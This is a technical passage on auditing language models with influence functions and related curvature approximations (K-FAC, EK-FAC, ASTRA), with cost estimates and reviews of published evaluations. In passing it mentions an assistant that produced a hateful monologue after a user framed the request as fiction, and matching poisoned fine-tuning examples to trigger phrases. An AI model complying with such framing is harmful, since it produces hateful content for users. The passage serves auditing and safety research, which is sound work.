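The step size α must be smaller than one divided by the largest eigenvalue. In the two-weight example, with eigenvalues of 11 and 1 and no damping, a step size of 0.08 satisfies this. Each iteration then removes 88% of the error along the steep direction but only 8% along the flat one, so it takes 56 iterations to bring the flat direction within 1% of the right answer. The number of iterations grows with the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, reaching about 4,600 at a ratio of 1,000.

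In *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) show that stopping the solver after J iterations has roughly the effect of adding 1/(αJ) to the damping, which suppresses the flat directions most. To test how much those directions matter, they restricted the solution on two small image datasets to directions with eigenvalues above a threshold, which they varied from 0.1 down to 0.00001. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) was clearly lower without the flat directions, and it kept rising as the solver improved them, long after the steep directions had settled.

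The large outlying eigenvalues that a short Lanczos run finds are a poor basis for attribution. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models* (2025) offers some support for this. On a tiny language model, Arnoldi iteration, which keeps only the dominant eigenvectors, gave poor estimates and took about 120 times as much computation as EK-FAC per query-document pair.

A product with the GGN takes about as much computation as an exact HVP. By the previous section's figures, 5,000 LiSSA iterations on 100,000 tokens each would take about 450 GPU-hours for each query on the 70-billion-parameter model.

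### From the Hessian to the Gauss-Newton matrix

The alternative is to simplify the matrix until it has an easy inverse. This takes several steps, and each one discards some curvature.

The Hessian is the sum of two terms, each averaged over the data:

H = average of JᵀH_out J + average of Σₖ rₖ∇²fₖ

J lists how each output of the network changes with each weight, and H_out is the curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs. In the second term, rₖ is the slope of the loss with respect to output k, and ∇²fₖ is the curvature of that output with respect to the weights. The GGN is the first term alone, which would equal the whole Hessian if the outputs were linear in the weights.

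Suppose a network with one weight w outputs w², the target is 4, and the loss is ½(w² − 4)². The second derivative of the loss is 4w² + 2(w² − 4), and the GGN keeps only the first term. At w = 1 the two terms are 4 and −6, so the true curvature is −2 while the GGN is 4. At w = 2 the output equals the target, so the second term is zero and the true curvature and the GGN are both 16.

A language model never predicts text that well, but the second term would still average out if the model's probabilities matched the true frequencies in every context. Granziol found large negative eigenvalues in a 70-billion-parameter model, which suggest that the term does not always average out, if they are genuine. The GGN has no negative eigenvalues, so it cannot replace the Hessian when an auditor wants to measure the loss landscape.

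For language models, the GGN equals the Fisher information matrix, so it can be estimated in practice from gradients, provided that each "correct" next token is sampled from the model's own predictions. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, warn that using the actual next token produces a different matrix with less favourable properties. This mistake is easy to make because ordinary training code uses the actual tokens.

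### Layer blocks and Kronecker factors

The next step is to ignore curvature between layers. This leaves one block of the GGN for each layer, G₁ to G_L, and each block can be inverted separately.

If each weight in the two-weight example is treated as its own layer, the approximation changes the Hessian's rows from (9, 4) and (4, 3) to (9, 0) and (0, 3). The IHVP for the document with gradient (2, 1) is then (0.22, 0.33) instead of (0.18, 0.09), and the IHVP for the document with gradient (1, −2) is (0.11, −0.67) instead of (1, −2). The approximation keeps the two documents in the same order by IHVP length, but the second IHVP is now only 1.7 times as long as the first instead of eleven times.

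Even a single block is far too large. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs has 67 million weights, so its block has 4.5 × 10¹⁵ entries. K-FAC, which James Martens and Roger Grosse devised in 2015 to speed up training, gets around this by using the structure of the gradient. For one token, the gradient of a layer's weights is the product of the layer's input, a, and the gradient at its output, s. The block is then an average of Kronecker products. A Kronecker product, written ⊗, multiplies every entry of one matrix by the whole of another. K-FAC averages the two parts separately:

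G_ℓ = E[aaᵀ ⊗ ssᵀ] ≈ E[aaᵀ] ⊗ E[ssᵀ] = A ⊗ S

A has 4,096 rows and S has 16,384, so together they have 285 million entries. They are also easy to invert, because the inverse of A ⊗ S is A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹. If V is the part of the vector for this layer, arranged in the same shape as its weights, the result is

S⁻¹ V A⁻¹

K-FAC's approximation is exact for a block whose inputs and output gradients are independent, but in real networks they are not. Suppose a layer has one weight and two tokens, and the input a and output gradient s are (1, 3) for the first token and (3, 1) for the second. The true curvature is the average of a²s², which is 9. K-FAC multiplies the average of a² by the average of s² and gets 5 × 5 = 25. If the pairs were (1, 1) and (3, 3), the true value would be 41, and K-FAC would still give 25.

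### Eigenvalue correction and damping

EK-FAC corrects this kind of error. The eigenvectors of A ⊗ S come from combining each eigenvector of A with each eigenvector of S, and K-FAC takes the product of the two eigenvalues as the curvature in that direction. EK-FAC keeps the directions but measures the curvature along each one. A second pass through the data computes fresh gradients, again with sampled tokens, and expresses them in these directions:

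Λᵢ = E[(component of the gradient along direction i)²]

This gives exactly 9 in the one-weight layer, but it only partly corrects the error in a real layer, because EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors, which usually differ from the true eigenvectors of the block.

The second pass also accounts for dependence between tokens in language models. The gradient for a passage of text is a sum over its tokens. If the T tokens contributed independently, the curvature would grow in proportion to T, and if they all contributed identically, it would grow with T². For 512 tokens, the two cases differ by a factor of 512. Grosse and colleagues point out that the growth probably varies by direction, closer to T for grammar and closer to T² for the topic of a text. They compute A and S as if tokens were independent and then use the gradient of the whole passage for Λ, which makes the curvature along each direction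 right on average.

Damping enters last. With Q for the matrix of eigenvectors, the approximate IHVP is

(G + λI)⁻¹v ≈ Q(Λ + λI)⁻¹Qᵀv

so damping simply adds λ to every eigenvalue before the division. Grosse and colleagues set it to a tenth of the layer's average eigenvalue. In the two-weight example that would be 0.6. Estimating the small eigenvalue as 0.1 instead of 1 would then make the divisor 0.7 instead of 1.6, and the result 2.3 times too large instead of ten times. The price is that the eigenvalues 11 and 1 now act like 11.6 and 1.6, which reduces the contrast between the steep and flat directions from 11 to about 7. Damping also changes what an influence score means, because it penalises solutions far from the current weights.

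### Combining the two routes

Iterative solvers converge slowly but can in principle reach the right answer for G + λI. EK-FAC is fast, but more computing time does not make it more accurate. Wang and colleagues combine them in an algorithm called ASTRA, which runs the LiSSA iteration and passes each correction through the EK-FAC inverse:

x ← x − α(G_EK-FAC + λI)⁻¹[(G + λI)x − v]

If x starts at zero and α is 1, the first iteration gives the EK-FAC answer, and later ones reduce its error. This method is faster than plain LiSSA. In the two-weight example, using the simplified matrix with rows (9, 0) and (0, 3) in place of EK-FAC, the IHVP for (1, −2) comes within 1% of the true value after 18 iterations instead of 56.

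Wang and colleagues ran 200 iterations for small networks and 300 for GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on 4,656 Wikipedia passages and retrained it 1,000 times to obtain the ground truth. ASTRA scored higher than EK-FAC in almost all of their settings, often with an LDS of around 0.5. The score rose most for a small convolutional image network, from 0.25 to 0.6. K-FAC needs further assumptions to handle convolutions. Language models do not use convolutions, so an auditor should not expect a gain of that size. The 0.6 also comes from averaging over several separately trained copies of the network, and nobody will train extra copies of a leading model for an audit.

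Each GPT-2 iteration used 16 passages of 512 tokens, and the whole run used 2.5 million tokens. At that batch size, ASTRA would take about 2 GPU-hours per query for the 70-billion-parameter model. At 100,000 tokens per iteration, which a larger model might need, each query would take 27 GPU-hours. ASTRA removes the errors that come from layer blocks and Kronecker factors, but it still uses the damped GGN instead of the Hessian.

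### Which step loses the most accuracy

Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, measured the damage from each simplification, using networks small enough to compute the exact Hessian. They trained the networks to recognise handwritten digits in 8-by-8-pixel images, using 1,617 training examples, and varied the depth, the width and the number of epochs, or passes through the data. For each setting they trained about 5,000 networks, 50 on each of 100 random subsets of the examples. The exact Hessian had the best LDS or tied with the GGN, and the LDS fell with each further simplification, from layer blocks to EK-FAC to K-FAC.

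They also measured how far each approximate inverse was from undoing the true Hessian. For networks with eight layers, the four steps from the Hessian to K-FAC had these shares of the total error and of the total fall in LDS:

| Step | Error after 10, 100 and 1,000 epochs | Fall in LDS after 10, 100 and 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Hessian to GGN | 4%, 3%, 0% | 72%, 19%, 5% |
| GGN to layer blocks | 7%, 13%, 8% | 13%, 26%, 47% |
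| Layer blocks to EK-FAC | 30%, 27%, 51% | −2%, 30%, 9% |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60%, 58%, 41% | 18%, 24%, 39% |

The paper's abstract attributes most of both the error and the lost influence quality to K-FAC's wrong eigenvalues. Its tables support this for the error in most settings, but not for the LDS, where the eigenvalues never account for more than 46% of the fall. After 10 epochs, replacing the Hessian with the GGN caused 4% of the error but 72% of the fall in LDS. A small error can lower the LDS a lot if it affects directions that matter for influence estimates. After 1,000 epochs, dropping the curvature between layers caused the largest share of the fall, but the methods were close together by then, so the total fall was smaller. It is hard to tell which training length best resembles that of a large language model, which typically sees most of its data about once but takes far more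 training steps than these networks did.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, reported that the eigenvalue correction made almost no difference in a language model. They trained a GPT-2-type model on 5.6 billion tokens and checked how often influence scores retrieved the sentences it had learned a point of grammar from. With a damping setting of 0.1, an average of 56.1% of the top ten sentences were relevant under EK-FAC and 55.9% under K-FAC. At 0.01, the figures were 55.4% and 55.0%. On a smaller set of queries, the two methods' rankings correlated at 0.97 or higher.

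The two papers may disagree because they used different tests. Retrieval only requires some relevant sentences to reach the top ten, whereas the LDS adds up the scores of every document in a subset, so a few badly scaled scores can ruin it. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because a correlation of 0.97 means that the two methods ranked the candidates almost identically before anyone applied a test.

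Damping is a more likely cause. Hong and colleagues used no damping. They discarded eigenvalues below 0.0001 and inverted the rest in full, so any error in a small eigenvalue directly affected the result. Suppose the true eigenvalue is 0.009 and K-FAC estimates 0.025, the same ratio as in the one-weight layer. Without damping, the inverses are 111 and 40. Adding 0.1 to both eigenvalues changes the inverses to 9.2 and 8.0. When Sindlinger and colleagues reduced the damping, the gap in retrieval doubled, but only from 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points, which is too small a change to show whether damping is the cause.

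They also rescaled every gradient to the same length after applying the curvature, which cancels any error that makes all of a document's scores too large or too small. Their examples were single sentences, which left less correlation between tokens for the second pass to correct. Either choice could have hidden a benefit that would appear with long documents and unscaled gradients.

Nobody has yet repeated the language-model comparison with less damping and judged it by retraining, which would distinguish between these explanations. Until someone does, an auditor can fit both versions and compare their rankings on the audit's own queries. The correction adds little to the budget, so a small expected benefit is enough to justify it.

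### The block-diagonal test

Granziol and Juarev make a more serious objection, which is that ignoring curvature between layers can "fail catastrophically" in language models. They took a random vector v and compared two products for each layer. One was that layer's part of Hv. The other was the same part after they had set v to zero in every other layer. If there were no curvature between layers, the two would be identical, with a relative error of 0 and a cosine similarity of 1. (The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.)

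For a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters and 28 layers, the average relative error was 0.94 and the cosine 0.31. For a fine-tuned DeepSeek coding model with 1.3 billion parameters and 24 layers, the error was 1.21 and the cosine 0.00.

The relative error near 1 for Qwen shows that there is substantial curvature between layers, but not that it overwhelms the curvature within them. A random vector has a component in every layer, so each layer's part of Hv contains one contribution from its own block and 27 from the blocks that connect it to other layers. Suppose that all layers are the same size and that each connecting block is half as large as the layer's own in Frobenius norm. The contributions are independent, so their squared lengths add up. If the layer's own contribution has a squared length of 1, the other 27 together have 27 × ¼ = 6.75. The expected relative error is then √(6.75/7.75)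 = 0.93 and the expected cosine is √(1/7.75) = 0.36, both close to the measured values.

The coding result is probably weak evidence about curvature. For a random vector, the contribution from a layer's own block should be unrelated to the contributions from the other blocks, so the cosine should on average be positive and the relative error below 1. An error of 1.21 with a cosine of zero is what one would expect from two unrelated vectors, the second about 0.7 times as long as the first. Numerical noise could produce that, as could using different batches for the two products. Granziol and Juarev ran this test in mixed precision with the model in training mode, which can leave dropout on and make a finite difference inaccurate.

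Neither result shows that influence rankings are wrong, because the test multiplies random vectors by the Hessian, while attribution multiplies the gradient of a real query by the inverse of the damped GGN. Hong and colleagues provide better evidence that the approximation does harm, because they measured its effect on attribution. Dropping the curvature between layers caused 9% of the fall in LDS in networks with one hidden layer and 26% in networks with eight, which is still far fewer than the dozens in large language models.

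ASTRA tests this more directly because it uses the whole GGN. If the auditor runs it on a few important queries and gets the same top documents as with EK-FAC, the layer-block and Kronecker approximations have not changed the finding.

### Pricing the fit

Suppose the auditor fits EK-FAC on 10 million tokens of representative training data, using one pass to estimate A and S and another to estimate the corrected eigenvalues. Computing the gradients for both passes takes about 6 GPU-hours for a 70-billion-parameter model. For layers like the one above, updating the factors and rotating the gradients adds roughly 8.5 operations per weight for each token to the usual six, for a total of about 14. If every layer had this shape, there would also be about 1,040 matrices with 16,384 rows, and computing their eigenvectors at a minute per matrix would add another 17 GPU-hours.

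Memory is the tighter limit. For the example layer, in 32-bit numbers:

| What to store | Entries | Size |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | 67 million | 0.27 GB |
| Full block of the GGN | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ | 18 million GB |
| K-FAC factors | 285 million | 1.1 GB |
| EK-FAC eigenvectors and eigenvalues | 352 million | 1.4 GB |

EK-FAC stores M/P + P/M + 1 numbers per weight for a layer with M inputs and P outputs. That is 5.25 here and 3 for a square layer. For 70 billion weights in layers of this shape, the total is about 1.5 terabytes, more than twice the 640 gigabytes of GPU memory on a server with eight H100s.

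Because EK-FAC treats each layer separately, the auditor can fit a quarter of the layers at a time without losing accuracy. Each quarter can be processed on one server, with 370 gigabytes of memory for the factors and 140 for the model. However, the gradient passes have to run four times, so the whole fit takes about 50 GPU-hours, or six hours on that server. ASTRA is harder to split up because it needs every layer's factors at every iteration, along with several vectors that each have one entry per model weight. It would need about four servers, or a lot of slow reading from disk.

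Dividing each layer into smaller blocks can also shrink the factors. Grosse and colleagues did this for their largest models, which had up to 52 billion parameters. Splitting the 16,384 outputs of the example layer into four groups would cut the storage from 5.25 numbers per weight to 2.25, but would ignore curvature between the groups.

They also left out the attention weights and analysed only the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which hold most of a transformer's parameters. This may lose too much accuracy for the little fitting time it saves. In the tiny language model of the multi-stage study, which had about 1.6 million such weights, leaving out attention lowered the accuracy score from 0.61 to 0.52. It cut scoring time by a quarter but fitting time by only 2%.

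Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, go much further and fit EK-FAC to the weights of a single component, such as one attention head. They applied this to models of up to 7 billion parameters, and the computation grew more slowly than model size. When they retrained models of up to 160 million parameters without the most influential training samples (at most 10% of the total), the chosen heads emerged later or more weakly. Removing random samples had no such effect. An auditor can use this shortcut only after identifying the component that produces the behaviour, and the scores then apply to that component rather than to the behaviour as a whole.

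Once the fit is complete, each new query is almost free. Multiplying by the eigenvectors, dividing by the eigenvalues and multiplying back takes about 15 seconds of processor time, not counting any reading from disk:

| Method | One-off fit, GPU-hours | Each IHVP, GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| LiSSA, 5,000 iterations of 100,000 tokens | 0 | 450 |
| EK-FAC, fitted on one server | 50 | Less than 0.01 |
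| ASTRA, 300 iterations | 50 | 2 to 27 |

These compute requirements leave little reason to use LiSSA, especially since Grosse and colleagues found EK-FAC about as accurate. For most audits, it makes sense to fit EK-FAC once, use it for every query, and keep ASTRA for the two or three queries on which a serious finding depends.

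## Tracing a behaviour to training data with influence functions

In tests on small models, influence functions pick out the training data behind a behaviour much more often than chance would, but they predict the results of retraining only roughly. On a large model, most of the compute goes on calculating a gradient for every candidate document, so the total depends mainly on how much data the auditor searches.

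### Deriving the formula

Suppose training has found the weights θ that minimise L, the average loss over N documents. Now give one document, d, extra weight by adding ε times its own loss, ℓ_d. At the new minimum the total gradient is zero:

∇L(θ) + ε∇ℓ_d(θ) = 0

The minimum moves as ε changes. Differentiating with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

H(dθ/dε) + g_d = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹g_d

where H is the Hessian of L and g_d is the document's gradient. If f measures the behaviour and has the gradient g_f, the chain rule gives the influence formula:

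df/dε = −g_fᵀH⁻¹g_d

Each document already has a weight of 1/N in the average, so deleting one means setting ε to −1/N. The predicted change in f is then g_fᵀH⁻¹g_d / N.

A model with one weight shows how accurate the prediction is. Suppose it learns the average of the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 by minimising ½(w − x)², averaged over the four numbers x. The trained weight is 4 and the Hessian is 1. The gradient for the number 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, so the formula predicts that deleting it will change w by −6/4, from 4 to 2.5. The true answer is 2. The predicted change has the right sign but is 25% too small, because one number in four is a large part of the data. With 1,000 numbers the error would be 0.1%. The error grows when a group is deleted. If 3 and 10 are both deleted from the original four numbers, the formula predicts a change of −1.25, but the true change is −2.5.

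The derivation assumes that training reached a true minimum, that the Hessian has an inverse and that the change in the data is small. The first two assumptions fail for large language models, because developers stop training long before the gradient reaches zero and the Hessian has eigenvalues that are zero or negative. The third is reasonable for one document among billions, but not for a tenth of a fine-tuning set.

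### The question that damped influence answers

In practice, auditors replace H with G + λI, the damped Gauss-Newton matrix from the previous section. Bae, Ng and colleagues showed in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, then what is the Question?* (2022) that the result then estimates a quantity they called the proximal Bregman response, rather than the effect of retraining without the document.

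Start from the finished model, with weights θ₀, and adjust the weights to minimise

D(θ, θ₀) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² + εℓ_d(θ)

D measures how far the predictions on the training data have moved from those of the finished model. It is a Bregman divergence, hence the name. At ε = 0 the minimum is θ₀, even if the company stopped training early, because nothing has moved. The curvature there is exactly G + λI, so repeating the derivation gives −g_fᵀ(G + λI)⁻¹g_d.

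For the previous section's network, whose output is w², D is ½(w² − 1)² when the trained weight is 1. The curvature of D at w = 1 is 4, which matches the Gauss-Newton value, while the true curvature of the loss there is −2.

A high score means that the finished model is sensitive to the document while its other predictions stay roughly the same. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) therefore interpret the scores in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* as responses to extra weight on a sentence, not as forecasts of retraining without it. The distinction matters when data are redundant. If a thousand near-copies of a document teach a dangerous procedure, each may score low because the other 999 keep the model's predictions roughly the same, even though the group as a whole is the cause.

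### Seed noise

The effect of leaving out a document varies with the random seed, so retraining does not give a single right answer either. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) therefore treat a trained model as one draw from a distribution and ask how removing data shifts that distribution.

Suppose removing a document raises a loss by 0.001 on average, and the loss varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.01. Estimating the effect with a standard error of half its size would take 800 training runs with the document and 800 without it.

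Pairing the runs reduces this number. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) on 1,024 text sequences. For each of 50 seeds, they trained one model on all the sequences and 50 models that each lacked one sequence, keeping the initial weights and data order the same within a seed. After 2,550 runs, the average rank correlation between their influence scores and the measured effects was 0.40. They averaged the scores over the 50 models trained on all the sequences, whereas an auditor usually has only one such model.

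### From regression to large language models

Frank Hampel introduced influence functions in 1974 to study how sensitive statistical estimates are to individual observations, and Dennis Cook applied similar ideas to regression in 1977. Koh and Liang brought them to neural networks in 2017. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues applied them to language models with about 50 billion parameters, using EK-FAC to approximate the curvature. They found that the most influential texts for small models often shared words with the query, while those for large models were more often related to it by theme. But influence fell to nearly zero when they reversed the order of the key phrases in a text.

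TrackStar, a method from Google researchers, later covered a complete pretraining set of 160 billion tokens for a model with 8 billion parameters. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* that TrackStar's stored gradients can take up to 87 terabytes.

### Running an attribution

The auditor first chooses a behaviour and a measure of it that has a gradient. A description such as "the model helps with weapons" has no gradient, so the auditor might instead use the log-probability of a specific harmful answer. Averaging over many answers is better, because a single answer covers only a small part of the behaviour. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, measured the average log-probability of suitable replies to 300 questions that a model should decline to answer.

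Contrasting two answers is often more precise than using one alone. For a failed refusal, the auditor can subtract the log-probability of refusing from that of complying, so that wording common to both answers largely cancels. In grammar tests by Sindlinger and colleagues, the correct sentence alone was enough to find the relevant data for two of four constructions, but the other two required a contrast with an incorrect sentence.

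Some behaviours are easier to recognise than to specify. For these, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, an open-source attribution library, provide a measure borrowed from reinforcement learning. The model generates several answers to a prompt, another model scores each for the behaviour, and the measure is

f = average of (rᵢ − r̄) log p(answerᵢ)

where rᵢ is the score of answer i and r̄ is the average score. Its gradient points towards answers that show more of the behaviour than average. The attribution then depends on the judge, so the auditor should check a sample of its scores by hand.

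The second step is to fit the curvature. If the company pretrained the model and then fine-tuned it, the auditor can usually take all the gradients at the fine-tuned weights. The multi-stage study introduced in the previous section offers a formula that keeps the two stages apart:

g_fᵀ(H_ft + αI)⁻¹H_pt⁻¹g_d

H_ft is the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss, H_pt is the Hessian of the pretraining loss, and α reflects how closely fine-tuning kept to the pretrained weights. The document's gradient comes from the pretrained model. This calculation requires the checkpoint from the end of pretraining and a second curvature fit. It is necessary only if fine-tuning replaced the output layer.

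The next step is to filter the documents, because computing gradients for a whole pretraining set takes too much compute. In the multi-stage study, the filter keeps the documents most similar in meaning to the query, but it may discard influential documents that don't resemble the query. In one model's fine-tuning data, Li, Le and colleagues found a conversation in which a user obtained a hateful monologue by presenting it as fiction, and the assistant reasoned about safety before complying. Two gradient-based methods ranked this conversation first for many sensitive queries, including one about a legal negligence case, while a search by representation similarity missed it. An auditor should therefore also score a random sample of the discarded documents. If 1% of them were highly influential, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one.

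Scoring then takes one dot product per document and query. Long or unusual documents can have very large gradients and dominate the results, so many researchers rescale every gradient to the same length, which introduces its own bias. When Sindlinger and colleagues searched for the sources of facts, 22% of the top results were fragments without a finite verb, such as a dateline with a city and a date. They attribute this to the rescaling, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

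The auditor then reads the top-ranked documents, but their apparent relevance is weak evidence that they influenced the behaviour. On the open model OLMo-3-7B, a language-model judge rated documents found by representation similarity as more relevant than those found by LoGRA, an influence method that uses compressed gradients. Yet one extra training step on LoGRA's documents raised the probability of the target answer nearly four times as much as a step on the others. This training-step test favours gradient methods, because they select documents whose gradients would have that effect, so it cannot replace retraining.

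The last step is to retrain the model without the top documents, retrain it without an equal number of random ones, and compare the results. Both versions should use the same seeds and data order. This is usually within budget for fine-tuning data, but for pretraining data the auditor will probably have to use a smaller model.

### How well the scores predict retraining

Quirke and colleagues compared four methods on GPT-2, which they fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. They retrained it 400 times on subsets of the data and calculated each method's average LDS over 50 test passages:

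| Method | What it computes | What it needs | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | The exact derivative through the whole training run | A repeatable run, with intermediate states saved | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | An approximate derivative through a few segments of the run | Several checkpoints, with a curvature fit for each | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | Damped influence at the final weights | The final weights | 0.26 |
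| TrackStar | Influence from compressed, rescaled gradients | The final weights | 0.18 |

All four also need the training documents. MAGIC runs the training and then works backwards through every update. With plain gradient descent and a learning rate of η, a document used at step t of T affects the behaviour by

−η g_fᵀ(I − ηH_T)…(I − ηH_{t+1})g_d

Here g_d is the gradient at step t, and each bracket describes how a later update passed on or erased the effect. SOURCE assumes the curvature and gradients stay constant within each segment, which leaves only a few distinct matrices. If the curvature never changed and the document appeared at every step of a very long run, the contributions would sum to −g_fᵀH⁻¹g_d, the influence formula. EK-FAC in effect treats the whole run as if it had happened at the final weights.

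The score of 0.98 is impressive, but the design of the test probably raised it. Bergson's trainer can repeat a run exactly, and it can delete a document without changing the order of the others by setting that document's loss to zero. If the 400 retrained models shared a seed in this way, the differences between them contained no seed noise. MAGIC's results also apply only to the run that it differentiates. If the company cannot reproduce the original run, the auditor has to repeat the fine-tuning and check that the behaviour comes back.

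Li, Le and colleagues obtained an LDS of 0.39 for EK-FAC, also with GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. They averaged five models per subset, which reduces noise in the ground truth and may explain part of the difference. With the same compressed gradients, a plain dot product scored 0.06, and adding an inverse curvature matrix, as LoGRA does, raised the score to 0.31. Representation similarity scored 0.01. On OLMo-3-7B, where they could only use the test with one extra training step, adding curvature improved the result by about a third.

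The top of a ranking can be useful even when the LDS is low, because the score covers every document and most have little effect. The clearest safety example is a biosecurity test by Quirke and colleagues. They took a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers had filtered dangerous biology out of its pretraining data, and fine-tuned it on 130 million tokens, mostly from a dataset of hazardous topics. They used MAGIC to score each token's effect on a biosecurity exam. Retraining without the top 10% of tokens raised the exam loss by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%.

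The ratio of about 21 is strong evidence that the ranking found the right tokens, but the absolute effect is small. If the loss is the average negative log-probability of the correct answer, a rise of 0.062 lowers that probability by about 6%. Deleting a tenth of the data barely weakened the model's knowledge, presumably because the remaining data covered much of the same material.

### Recovering data with a known property

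Another way to test attribution is to use cases where the source is known in advance. Sindlinger and colleagues chose a property, such as a grammatical construction, and trained one GPT-2-type model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus with every sentence that had the property removed. They kept only test items that the first model got right and the second got wrong, so the removed sentences had to be the source. Then they checked how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences had the property.

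For their largest models, the results of the best influence method compare as follows with BM25, a standard keyword search that gives more weight to rare words:

| Property | Influence, share of top ten | Keyword search |
|---|---|---|
| "There are" with a quantifier ("There are few cars") | Up to 86% | Lower |
| Word order in questions ("Which girls ran?") | Up to 51% | About equal |
| Words that need a negative ("not playing anymore") | Up to 51% | Lower |
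| Reflexives ("The boy hurt himself") | Up to 30% | 100% |
| Facts, mixed public-domain corpus | Up to 35% | Lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | Up to 26% | Lower |

K-FAC did best on grammar, TrackStar on facts, and gradients without curvature did worst throughout. Keyword search did best by a wide margin on reflexives because a search for "himself" finds sentences that contain it. Its low scores on facts are partly an artefact of the test, which compared a true statement with a false one, such as Paris being in France or in Germany, and so left only the two countries as search terms. Keyword search did much better when ranked on the true statement alone. Other researchers have also found that it beats TrackStar at retrieving texts that state a given fact.

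The weak results on facts may reflect how models learn facts as much as how well attribution works. Removing every sentence that mentioned both halves of a fact, along with many that mentioned only one, lowered accuracy by less than four percentage points. On Wikipedia, 66% of the top results under K-FAC mentioned only one half of the fact, and 19% mentioned both. Some of the results that mentioned only one half may have mattered, for example by making Paris a likely answer to any question about France. But an auditor who wants to find where a particular fact appeared in a model's training data should start with keyword search.

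To measure the effect of such indirect sentences, Dai and colleagues trained five models with 67 million parameters on Wikipedia and studied 15 grammatical constructions. For each construction, they set aside the sentences that contained it, then retrained without the 60,000 most influential of the rest (about 2.5% of the corpus). For every construction and in all five models, this lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency, with a median difference of 12 percentage points. Removing 60,000 sentences chosen by keyword search lowered accuracy less.

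The effect was also specific. Removing one construction's sentences lowered the score on that construction by a median of 11.4 points, but on the others by only 0.3. This is good evidence that influence functions can find causes that a text search would miss. However, the models were tiny and, unlike large models, were trained on the same data 40 times.

### Negative results and the replies to them

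Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that they mostly do not. In one experiment, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20 harmful examples and 230 harmless ones, which raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 0.2% to 90%. For each harmful answer, they then checked whether the training example ranked most influential was one of the harmful ones. With three gradient-based methods, it was in 0.1% to 7.3% of cases, compared with 8% for a random choice and 97.7% for representation similarity. Influence methods did better with Mistral 7B, at 10% to 21%, but still far worse than similarity. They were also poor at matching poisoned examples to the right trigger phrase when the data contained several.

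They offer three explanations: approximating the inverse Hessian introduces errors, the fine-tuned model may not have converged, and a change in the weights may not reflect a change in behaviour. On the first, they argue that the Hessian has few large eigenvalues, so the damped inverse is close to a multiple of the identity matrix and the curvature hardly matters. This holds in most directions, but not in the few with large eigenvalues, where gradients are largest. With a damping of 0.1, the damped inverse is 10 in a flat direction and about 0.09 in a direction with an eigenvalue of 11.

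The observation that harmful and harmless fine-tuning moved the weights equally far is not enough to support the third explanation, because influence depends on the direction of the movement as well as its length. The formula multiplies the change in weights by the gradient of the behaviour, so two changes of equal length can have opposite effects.

Later experiments weaken part of the criticism. Li, Zhao and colleagues did not test EK-FAC, and their methods gave similar results with and without curvature, which suggests that their approximations captured little of it. Results below chance point to bias rather than noise. A few harmless examples with large gradients could have caused this bias, and rescaling would have reduced their effect. Retraining by Dai and colleagues also showed that influence scores can find data with real effects. Still, the harmful examples were a cause of the behaviour,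 and the methods Li, Zhao and colleagues tested missed them. An auditor looking for a few bad examples in a fine-tuning set should also run a similarity search.

A newer negative result is harder to dismiss because it does use EK-FAC. Luo and colleagues ranked the fine-tuning data of four models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, by influence on declining unanswerable questions. They deleted the top or bottom 2.5% of examples, or doubled their weight, and retrained with the data in the same order. The effects were weak and inconsistent, and sometimes went in the wrong direction. Rewriting the answers in the selected examples to encourage or discourage declining did shift the behaviour as intended, and by more than rewriting random examples did.

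The ranking therefore found training examples that were useful to intervene on, but the formula did not reliably predict the effect of deleting them. Redundancy may explain this, since other examples could produce the same behaviour after the selected ones were deleted. If deletion has no effect in an audit, the auditor can try rewriting the examples, but a positive result would show only that those examples can change the behaviour, not that their original text caused it.

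### Bayesian influence functions

Kreer and colleagues avoid the inverse Hessian altogether. They let the weights wander at random near their trained values and record how the losses vary. If the loss on a document and the loss on the query tend to rise and fall together, the document probably supports the behaviour. The Bayesian influence is

−Cov(ℓ_d(w), f(w))

where Cov is the covariance over the sampled weights w. Each sampling step follows the training gradient, adds random noise and pulls the weights back towards their starting point with a strength γ. If the loss is roughly quadratic, the sampled weights have the covariance (H + γI)⁻¹, and the formula reduces to −g_fᵀ(H + γI)⁻¹g_d. The pull thus plays the role of damping. When the loss is not quadratic, the covariance also includes higher-order effects that the usual formula leaves out.

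On small image networks, the method matched EK-FAC's LDS but took about five times as long. It did worse than EK-FAC when Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 14 million parameters. They attribute this to the difficulty of sampling the weights properly. The method is faster than EK-FAC on large models with few candidates. For 400 text sequences and 18 queries, it was about 100 times faster on the largest models they timed, and it scored every pair of tokens.

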